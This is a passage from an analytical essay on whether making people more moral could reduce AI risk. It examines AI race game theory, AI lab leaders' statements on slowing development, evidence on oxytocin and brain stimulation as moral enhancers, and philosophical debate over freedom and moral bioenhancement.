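A morally better developer, though, would probably care more about the public than about a competitor's profits. Suppose racing adds 10 points of harm to other people, and a selfish developer begins to give this harm a weight of w. Racing gains the developer at most 2 points, so the developer holds back against any rival once 10w exceeds 2, or w exceeds 0.2. A modest concern for many strangers can therefore prevent racing where a much greater concern for one rival could not.

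This holds only if the developer's own racing makes things worse. If its rival will race anyway, the developer may believe that joining in adds no danger, or even makes the world safer.

### Why altruists might race

Imagine a laboratory head who wants only to prevent a disaster and thinks her laboratory is more careful than its rival. If both race, she expects an even chance of winning, with a 20% risk of disaster if she wins and a 35% risk if the rival does. The overall risk is the average, 27.5%. In this example, the risk is 30% if only the rival races, 15% if only she races, and 10% if both hold back. These numbers are illustrative.

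| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | 10% | 30% |
| She races | 15% | 27.5% |

If she trusts her rival to hold back, she should hold back too. If she expects the rival to race, racing lowers the risk from 30% to 27.5%. With these numbers, she should hold back only if she thinks the chance that her rival will too is greater than one in three. She already chooses whichever option has the lower risk, so making her care more about humanity would not change her decision, but giving her a reason to trust her rival could.

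The rival may be just as altruistic and reason the same way. Both then race, each believing that racing makes the world safer, although they can't both be the more careful one. If the risk were really 35% whoever won, her racing would raise it from 30% to 35%. In this example, her racing reduces the risk only if the risk after she wins is below 25%. An honest view of her own laboratory would therefore help more than extra concern for humanity, and it may be harder to acquire.

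The history of the leading AI companies resembles this example. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Ambition and money no doubt played a part too, but idealism and distrust have repeatedly led people to start another competitor.

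Selfish developers can also face a problem of trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone) and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so what each firm expects of the other can decide whether they race.

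*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar result for a simpler game between players who are either always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe player's chance of losing everything is below about 52%, always being unsafe is the only equilibrium. Between 52% and 92%, always being safe is also an equilibrium. The exact figures depend on the game's payoffs, but they show that self-interest alone can fail to produce caution even when the private risk is large.

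Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms ignore harm to the public, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of it. Greater patience would also help. Moral improvement might increase both concern for the public and patience, since the faults Persson and Savulescu emphasise include indifference to strangers and to the distant future. But better motives do not let one firm see what another is doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

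### Hostility, competitors and information

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), treats hostility as a quantity in a model of n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

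A team gives its own success a value of 1, a disaster a value of 0 and a rival's success a value of 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. It also accepts an extra risk of about ε/n, because its own precautions matter only if it wins. The gain and the loss balance when

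s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive further formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
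| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, which supports the hope that better attitudes would help, but the size of the benefit varies greatly. Halving enmity eliminates the risk for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, but only reduces it from 83% to 67% for five teams that know everyone's capability. Merging those five teams into two would reduce the risk about as much, even at the same level of enmity.

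Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict the effect of information in Armstrong and colleagues' older model. The results differ because the models give players different options. In the older model, teams choose their precautions once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time. A firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the prospect of this response discourages cheating. Real laboratories can also respond to each other, so the newer result is more relevant to an agreement between them. But they may also panic when a competitor catches up, as the older model suggests. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

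### Five well-meaning developers

Even developers who share goals and trust each other's intentions can cause a disaster by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a certain step alone. Each person estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if even one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead. Such steps therefore happen too often, even though nobody is selfish and nobody's estimates are biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

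Suppose five well-meaning developers have each built a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If better judgement halved each developer's error rate, the chance would still be 23%. If at least three of the five had to agree to a release, the chance would fall below 1% even at the original error rate. Developers who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote would help less in practice, but it could still prevent one overly optimistic developer from releasing a model alone.

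One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormously powerful explosion and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were likely to have the same idea and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his disclosure was a mistake, but fear of a rival led a conscientious man to help start what he had tried to prevent.

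Some moral qualities could weaken the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person considering a step should ask what it would be worth if she turned out to be the most optimistic member of the group. In one of their examples, the true values and the errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who decides alone should act if her estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. Making this adjustment requires humility rather than kindness, as well as a rough idea of how many others face the same choice.

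*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely avoid the problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly favour conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Dissenters have sometimes been right when everyone else was wrong. The curse can also block a good action. If a pause in AI development needs every developer's cooperation, one developer who wrongly considers the pause harmful can prevent it. A moral education that taught people to follow their own consciences might make both problems worse.

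### What laboratory heads have said

AI companies are racing even though some of their leaders recognize the danger. Häggström, writing in August 2025, points out that Altman and Amodei had both spoken publicly about the possibility of human extinction, and that in 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. Häggström suggests that the race continues because of commercial incentives, confidence that "we can handle it", each company's belief that it must get there first, and the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway. The last two are beliefs about other people, which better motives alone would not change.

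In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

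*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei had proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that laboratories in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

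These statements suggest that the leaders would rather slow down together, as in the distrust example, than take advantage of a restrained rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The statements alone can't establish this, because even a selfish developer would like its competitors to slow down. Admitting the outside evaluators is better evidence, because it places some burden on the company and can show rivals whether the company is keeping its promises.

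*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes 2026) cites Anthropic's view that a pause by only one laboratory would change who the front-runner is without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. The result is the same in the game where only one side improves. Amodei has nonetheless described a way for one company's good conduct to spread. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that attract staff or customers. It seems less likely to work for long delays, which give customers a reason to leave.

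In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between what Anthropic does alone and what it would accept under a common rule gives a rough idea of how much competition limits its restraint.

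Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He calculates that even over six generations of models, they would add up to less than three months of delay. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do, and he wants the laboratories to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Amodei replies in effect that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that people can build it safely.

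Much of this dispute depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and whether its example would influence them. If it is much safer and they would race regardless, stopping could increase the danger. If it isn't, or if a dramatic stop would persuade governments to act, Häggström's advice to stop would reduce it. Both men could have excellent motives and still disagree. Distrust between countries makes the problem harder, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic".

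### Imposing a risk on everyone

A morally better leader might also ask whether she has the right to take such a risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI developers have an even stronger duty to hold back, because they don't know the probability of disaster, they endanger billions of people and they have not asked for permission. He accepts that advanced AI could do vastly more good than saving five minutes, but doesn't think this makes up for how much more people could lose.

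The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of human extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A leader could consider each release an acceptable risk while the industry as a whole made extinction more likely than not. To avoid this, she would have to count other companies' risks as well as her own.

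Häggström wants democratic consent from voters who understand the issue. He doesn't think every person should have a veto, since that would stop almost any large project. A conscientious executive could support this and refuse to treat her good intentions as a substitute for consent. But good intentions would not give her the public's consent, and an executive who was sure of her own virtue might be less inclined to ask for it.

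### How the benefit varies

The following estimates assume that a programme of moral improvement works on the people it reaches, which is a generous assumption.

| Source of risk | Whose motives matter most | Likely benefit of better motives |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Developers who test and release models | Moderate: more caution and honesty, but no technical solution |
| Misuse | Attackers, and developers who decide on safeguards | Small for attackers, who are hard to reach; moderate for developers |
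| Seizure of power | A few political, military and company leaders, and the people they still depend on | Large if it reaches the leaders, but those who most need it are the least likely to accept it |
| Development race | All leading developers and their governments | Small if only one side improves; large if all improve and can trust one another |
| Value lock-in | Whoever controls AI systems that obey | Potentially very large, and greater as alignment improves |

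## Can drugs or brain stimulation make people more moral?

Better motives could reduce some AI risks only if somebody knows how to produce them. The main biomedical candidates are oxytocin, drugs that raise serotonin, and electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain. Oxytocin, given as a nasal spray, is a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. Serotonin is a chemical messenger in the brain, and many antidepressants raise its level. Researchers have tested all three approaches on volunteers, mostly young and healthy, for changes in trust, generosity, guilt and willingness to harm others.

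### How the tests work

Much of the evidence comes from games that people play for real money. In the trust game, the first player can send some of her money to a stranger. The experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to give back. If she sends 10 euros, he receives 30. He can keep it all, or he can return 15 so that both end up better off. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The ultimatum game lets the second player reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may therefore come from fear of rejection, which can't explain generosity in the dictator game.

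Other experiments use imagined dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person in order to save several.

Some of these tests may not measure morality. People may send money to a stranger out of kindness or because they hope to get more back. More trust might help two AI developers who would each hold back if they expected the other to, but only if that expectation is correct. A laboratory head who became more trusting of a cheating rival or a deceptive model would make worse decisions.

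Researchers give some participants a placebo spray or sham stimulation to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of expecting one. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* (Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, usually for 5 to 20 minutes. The current changes how readily brain cells fire but does not itself make them fire. Anodal stimulation makes them more excitable, and cathodal stimulation makes them less so. In the sham version, the device turns the current up and then back down at the start, so participants feel it on their skin but their brains get no effective stimulation.

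Magnetic stimulation uses a changing magnetic field instead. Rapid pulses generally make the targeted area more excitable, and slow ones make it less so. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, caution that nobody knows exactly what a particular pattern of stimulation does to the brain. Even when stimulation changes behaviour, the explanation for the change may be wrong.

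### Oxytocin and trust since 2005

In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported that men who had inhaled oxytocin sent more money in the trust game than men who had inhaled a placebo. Many studies followed, partly because a nasal spray is easy to use. Declerck, Boone and colleagues write in *Oxytocin and Trust* that the results were inconsistent, the samples were often small, and many supposed replications changed the procedure. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026) mentions a further criticism, that researchers formed hypotheses after they knew their results, which can make a coincidence look like a successful prediction.

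Declerck and colleagues, including Fehr, tried to settle whether oxytocin increases trust by testing 677 men in Germany and Belgium, and registered their main hypothesis in advance. Some of the men first sat around a table in groups of eight, much as in the original experiment, and then played with someone they had just met. Others stayed in private cubicles without meeting anyone. The team expected oxytocin to increase trust most among the men who had met, but it had no effect on them. It did seem to increase trust among the men in cubicles, but only those who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier. The team had not predicted this and advised caution, since a researcher who checks enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one by chance.

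Kroll and colleagues then repeated the 2005 experiment with 211 participants, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, and found no increase in trust. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that it is negligible, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect above a chosen size. The test was inconclusive on their own data, but when they added 321 participants from Declerck and colleagues' trial, it indicated that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

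The suggestion about distrustful men held up better. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues recruited 359 men with low trust scores, registered their prediction and had everyone play anonymously. The men who received oxytocin sent about 15% more than those who received the placebo, or an extra 75 cents for a man who would otherwise have sent 5 euros. Pooling these men with 219 from an earlier sample raised the increase to 16.9%, but the 359 alone are a cleaner test because the idea apparently came from the earlier data.

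This result doesn't fit perfectly with that of Kroll and colleagues, who looked for an influence of baseline trust and found none. Their sample was not limited to distrustful people, so it may have included too few to detect a modest effect. Social contact may also matter, since Vogt and colleagues' participants never met. But even among distrustful men, the effect was no stronger in the most distrustful, which is a little surprising if oxytocin makes up for a lack of trust. Fehr worked on the 2005, 2020 and 2026 studies, so confirmation from an unconnected team would be valuable.

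The review *Dose-response effects of exogenous oxytocin on social cognition* (2025) is more favourable. Most of the studies it covers used the standard dose and generally reported improvements in empathy, trust and the recognition of emotions. The larger registered trials deserve more weight, though, because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. On present evidence, oxytocin probably makes some distrustful men somewhat more trusting in anonymous games and does little for trust in general.

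### Guilt and the willingness to harm

Feelings about harming people are closer to what most people mean by morality. In *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 180 young adults in China to oxytocin, the related hormone vasopressin, or a placebo, and analysed results from 162 of them. Participants saw cartoons in which one person harms another, either deliberately or by accident, and rated how they would feel if they had caused the harm. Compared with the placebo, oxytocin increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm by a little over half a standard deviation, but made no difference to feelings about accidental harm.

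The same participants then considered dilemmas in which they could save several people by harming one. Those who had taken oxytocin were less willing than the placebo group to harm somebody directly, again by about half a standard deviation, but just as willing to cause harm indirectly.

Whether this is an improvement depends on one's view of ethics. People who think it wrong to sacrifice one person for others will welcome the change, while those who think the number of survivors matters most will conclude that oxytocin made the participants worse. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and oxytocin's effect on the participants doesn't show which side is right.

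The results are also less encouraging for AI risk than they first seem. Someone who releases a misaligned model doesn't intend the harm and never touches a victim, so her decision is more like the accidents and the indirect dilemmas, where oxytocin had no effect.

Zheng and colleagues also mention earlier experiments with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a class of antidepressants that includes citalopram. In several of them, raising serotonin made people more reluctant to harm others, both in moral decisions and in economic games. This reluctance may also lead people to accept unfair offers in the ultimatum game, because rejecting an offer hurts the person who made it. Similarly, an inspector might hesitate to fail an AI model that her colleagues had spent a year building. Doctors already prescribe SSRIs widely, and if the drugs greatly improved moral conduct, somebody would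 probably have noticed by now.

### Stimulating the brain

Yuan and colleagues combined 29 studies that compared a single session of tDCS with a sham session in healthy adults. Anodal stimulation slightly increased prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others), with an effect of g = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.43). This estimate allows for the fact that one study often supplies several measurements, and a simpler calculation gives 0.16. When Yuan and colleagues left out tests of empathy and of understanding other people's thoughts, the effect was 0.13 and the interval just included zero, so the evidence that stimulation changes how people act is weaker than it would appear from the main estimate.

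A larger meta-analysis by Camara, Sergiou and colleagues, *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation* (2026), covers 64 studies of empathy, prosocial behaviour and guilt. Stimulation meant to excite the brain again had a positive average effect. Camara and colleagues estimated it at 0.33 for anodal tDCS and 0.39 for rapid magnetic pulses, after removing one unusually influential study from each group.

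The effects behind these averages vary widely between studies. For anodal tDCS, Camara and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new, similar study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.38 to 2.04. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, stimulation would make people less caring in roughly a third of such studies. The same is true of the magnetic pulses. Some of this variation presumably comes from differences in the targeted area, the strength of the current and the test, so better methods might reduce it. For now, a doctor who wanted to make someone kinder would not know which method to choose.

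Camara and colleagues also found signs that unfavourable results on anodal tDCS had gone unpublished. Studies with several sessions reported smaller effects than single-session studies (0.16 versus 0.43), so there is little sign that the benefits build up with repeated sessions. Almost no studies checked whether the benefits lasted.

After reviewing 48 experiments, Darby and Pascual-Leone conclude that the results are mixed because morality depends on several mental processes rather than a single capacity. Changing one process can improve conduct in one situation and worsen it in another. In an experiment by Christian Ruff and colleagues, anodal stimulation of the right prefrontal cortex increased people's offers by about a third when the other player could punish a low offer, but reduced them when the other player could do nothing. The stimulation seems to have made people more responsive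 to the threat of punishment without making them more generous. A laboratory head who changed in this way might be more careful while regulators were watching but less careful otherwise.

### How much is an effect of 0.3?

An effect of g = 0.3 means that the average treated person scores 0.3 standard deviations higher than the average untreated person. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the curves overlap by about 88%. The average treated person scores higher than 62% of untreated people, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. If one person is picked at random from each group, the treated person has the higher score 58% of the time.

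Most people would hardly notice a change of this size in a colleague, but it could matter if only the least cautious people do serious damage. In the earlier example, five well-meaning developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model. If caution follows a bell curve and the least cautious 10% are the ones who would release it, making everyone more cautious by 0.3 standard deviations would reduce that share to 5.7%. The chance that at least one of the five releases the model would fall from 41% to 25%.

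That would be a large benefit from a small effect. But if the treatment made everyone less cautious by the same amount, the chance would rise to 59%, and the studies of brain stimulation vary too much to rule this out confidently. The calculation also assumes that real caution about AI would change as much as scores in a laboratory game, and the trials did not test this assumption.

### Choosing whom to treat

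A treatment that helps some people and makes others worse may be useful if doctors can tell which people it will help. Marsh, Jeske and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*. They gave 54 healthy men 60 euros and either oxytocin or a placebo. While lying in a brain scanner, the men read short descriptions of 40 strangers in need and could give each up to 1 euro. The researchers then divided the men into two groups by how much childhood abuse and neglect they remembered.

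| Childhood adversity | Average total gift with placebo | Average total gift with oxytocin |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | €20.01 | €9.46 |
| Higher | €8.22 | €15.68 |

Oxytocin nearly doubled giving among men with more childhood adversity and cut it by more than half among men with less. In a population with equal numbers of both, the average gift would fall from €14.12 to €12.57 if everyone took oxytocin. If only the men with more adversity took it, the average would be €17.85, about a quarter more than if nobody did.

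Each of the four groups had only 10 to 17 men, so these amounts could change a lot in a larger trial. Marsh made the same point in an interview for *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026), and added that the findings do not support using oxytocin to reverse the effects of childhood adversity.

Even if the pattern is real, it would be hard to use in an AI company. Somebody would have to ask the executives about childhood abuse and treat them differently depending on their answers. An executive who didn't want the treatment could lie. The company would also need to know which capacity each person lacked, since distrustful men like those in Vogt and colleagues' trial are not necessarily ungenerous like those in Marsh and colleagues' trial.

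The right target may also depend on whom a person is dealing with. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* refers to evidence that oxytocin promotes cooperation within a group and defensive aggression towards competing outsiders. In an AI development race, a treatment that made a laboratory's employees more loyal to each other and more hostile to a rival laboratory could make the race worse.

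Moral improvement would matter most in people who care least about others. Ordinary therapy works poorly for psychopathic offenders. Camara and colleagues explain that these offenders often recognise other people's emotions quite well but do not share them, so teaching them to understand emotions may only make them better manipulators. Brain stimulation is attractive because it might act directly on the missing feelings. Yet over 90% of the studies in Camara and colleagues' meta-analysis tested healthy adults, and the only study of psychopathic people found no effect. It appears to be a trial of 50 male forensic patients with addiction, in which ten sessions changed neither their empathy nor their psychopathic traits. One failed trial doesn't show that the approach can't work, and stimulating a different part of the brain might work better. But there is currently no good evidence that stimulation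 would help with the malevolent leaders who worry Althaus and Baumann.

### From a small gift to a release decision

Economic games are better evidence of generosity than questionnaires because players give up real money, and Yuan and colleagues defend the games as standardised models of real encounters. But people can behave quite differently outside the laboratory. In Marsh and colleagues' placebo group, the men with less childhood adversity gave away 20 euros in a single session, while they reported giving an average of about 37 euros to charity in the whole previous year. Perhaps they were freer with money the experimenters had just given them.

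Deciding whether to release an AI model resembles the experiment much less than giving to charity does. The men in the scanner had 15 seconds to decide about each stranger, and they knew the stranger's name, age and need. The head of an AI laboratory has weeks of meetings about people she can't identify, who may or may not come to harm. She stands to lose far more than a euro by holding back, and her board or investors may overrule her. She also has to interpret the test results, and generosity doesn't help with that. Generosity might even make her release the model sooner, if she hoped the model would lead to new medicines.

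The short duration of these effects is also a practical problem. Marsh and colleagues began their task 40 to 45 minutes after the spray, when they expected its effect on the brain to peak. The effects of tDCS can last more than an hour after a long enough session. A company would have to treat its executives before every important meeting, or find a treatment whose effects last for months. A brief treatment might do some good if it led to a lasting commitment, for example if an executive who felt unusually cooperative signed a binding agreement to allow outside inspections. But her rivals could reasonably doubt that she would keep to it after the effect wore off.

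### Blunted emotions and the case for research

Harris and several other critics worry that treatments would remove good emotions along with bad ones. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of 85 articles, calls this the "baby and bathwater" problem. Anger can lead to violence, but it also moves people to defend victims and confront wrongdoers. An engineer may report a bad test result because she is furious that her company hid it. A drug that made her calmer and more agreeable might stop her from reporting it, and her managers might still consider the treatment a success.

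Some experiments support the worry. Darby and Pascual-Leone describe one in which slow magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex made people punish offenders less severely, although they still judged the offenders just as blameworthy. They point out that someone who wants to become less aggressive might also become less willing to punish violent people, which she may not want. Improvement is still possible. A person who attacks strangers over small insults could be better for losing some of her anger. But researchers have to look for damage to other moral capacities, which they will miss if they measure only aggression or only generosity.

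Defenders of moral bioenhancement can accept almost all of this. Persson and Savulescu want research into methods they admit don't yet exist, so weak early results don't refute their position. Darby and Pascual-Leone also want more research. They think strengthening particular capacities could improve conduct on average, especially in people who start with little of them. But they doubt that such methods will ever change behaviour enough to justify making them compulsory, and they find it hard to imagine how anyone could develop a treatment that powerful with the present understanding of moral psychology.

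Specker and colleagues are more critical. They conclude that many authors overestimate what is feasible and pay remarkably little attention to safety and side effects. They would rather discuss treating people with serious moral deficits than improving humanity as a whole. Starting with such treatment is sensible, although the failed trial in forensic patients suggests that it will also be difficult.

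Research into drugs and brain stimulation for moral improvement is reasonable, but the head of an AI laboratory could not yet responsibly use either before her next release decision. To change that, researchers would need to treat people for months, register their predictions in advance, check for harm to other moral capacities and track behavior outside experiments. For instance, they could record whether treated employees report their own mistakes more often, including a year after treatment ends.

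## Would moral enhancement threaten freedom, and who would define it?

Even if such trials produced a drug that reliably strengthened people's will to do what they think right, some philosophers would oppose its use. Harris (2010) argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement. He fears that drugs or genetic changes aimed at moral feelings would take away people's freedom to do wrong. He calls this the freedom to fall, after Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

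Harris relies a good deal on literary quotation, so his critics have had to piece the argument together. It seems to go like this:

1. People often know what is right and fail to do it. Their freedom lies in this gap between knowing and doing.
2. Someone who cannot do wrong does not choose to do right.
3. Virtue requires choosing to do right, so someone who cannot do wrong cannot be virtuous.
4. Biomedical changes to moral feelings would make some wrongdoing impossible, whereas laws and education only give people reasons to avoid it.
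5. Such changes would therefore destroy freedom and virtue, and better behaviour would not make up for the loss.

Harris adds that he would not sacrifice freedom for survival. If he is right, showing that moral enhancement would prevent an AI catastrophe isn't enough to justify it, because it could still take away too much freedom. His objection concerns the more powerful methods that Persson and Savulescu hope for. It hardly applies to the treatments tested so far, which at best change conduct slightly.

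### Doing wrong and choosing to do wrong

Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris sometimes means the freedom to do wrong and sometimes the freedom to choose to do wrong. Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* illustrates the difference. After an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique, its violent protagonist, Alex, still begins to form violent intentions but becomes too nauseous to carry them out. Pugh compares this restriction on what Alex can do with a revised technique that would restrict what he can choose, by altering his emotions so that he never decided to attack anyone. If moral enhancement means giving people better motives, as it does for Douglas, only the revised technique could qualify.

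An AI laboratory could limit what its staff are able to do or change what they want to do. If copying a powerful model off the company's computers requires two people, an engineer can't steal it alone, but the rule doesn't change whether she wants to. A drug that removed her desire to steal the model would affect what she chooses. Most people would probably find the drug more intrusive.

Harris can't easily draw the line there. On Pugh's most sympathetic reading, Harris values free choices because they make a difference to the world, so the freedom to choose and the freedom to act are valuable together. Harris would then also have to object to the two-person rule and to prisons. Some defenders of preventive detention would even lock up people who have finished their sentences, solely because they seem likely to offend again.

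Harris has replied to a similar challenge that acceptable methods work through a person's understanding. But a naval prison once painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, a shade that studies had linked to less aggression, and violent confrontations fell. The paint gave the prisoners no reasons to behave better. One could conclude that painting the cells was wrong too, but then the objection applies to any influence that doesn't give people reasons, biological or not.

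Pugh also notes that wrongdoing can destroy the health, friendships and resources other people need to live well, so preventing it may protect the kind of life Harris cares about. This applies especially to the worst AI risks, since human extinction would end everyone's freedom.

### As free as someone who is already good

Persson and Savulescu reply that people given stronger moral motives would be as free as people who are already good. A conscientious engineer may find it unthinkable to hide a dangerous test result, but we still consider her free. She understands the reasons for reporting it and acts on them. If a treatment gave a less conscientious colleague the same motives, he would act for the same reasons and be just as free.

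They also argue that enhancement would leave people free whether or not freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human decisions. If the two are compatible, enhancement can change the causes of people's decisions so that they more often do what they think right, without making them less free. If freedom instead requires decisions that nothing fully determines, no treatment could fully determine those decisions either, so enhancement would not remove that freedom.

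This argument overlooks two possibilities. If freedom comes in degrees, a treatment might reduce it by making one decision overwhelmingly likely. The origin of a motive may also matter. If a hypnotist makes a man want to give away his savings, the man acts on his own desire but perhaps not freely. Pugh explains that some philosophers regard a desire as truly a person's own only if it has the right kind of history, which a desire that bypassed her reasoning may lack. The philosopher David DeGrazia proposes a more permissive test, roughly whether the person identifies with the desire and would not, on careful reflection, find its source alienating. An engineer would probably pass this test if she asked for a drug because she was ashamed of giving in to pressure, but she would fail it if her employer slipped the drug into her coffee.

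Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, respond to Harris's fear that treatment would bypass reasoning. They define greater sympathy as a capacity to feel more sympathy when there is reason to feel it, and a drug that clouded people's view of the reasons would not count as an improvement. They also believe that women are generally more sympathetic than men, and suggest that enhancement could make men more like women in this respect. Harris agrees that women are no less free than men.

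Their reply is most convincing when applied to people with weak wills. If a laboratory head believes she should delay a release but gives in to her investors, stronger motivation would help her do what she already judges best and arguably make her freer. The reply is less convincing when applied to someone who doesn't care about the public at all, because the treatment would give him aims he never had and might not have wanted.

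### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu also question whether people need the freedom to do wrong. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a woman decides to do the right thing for good reasons. Without her knowledge, a mechanism in her brain would have changed her mind if she had been about to decide otherwise, but it never had to. She could not have decided wrongly, yet she seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Harris compares her to someone in a locked room who doesn't know it is locked but is still not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that if the person in the room wants to stay, she still stays freely.

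The God Machine, an imaginary computer, extends this mechanism to everyone. It monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. If someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents something worse. Harris objects that nobody could learn from moral mistakes in such a world. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from the smaller ones.

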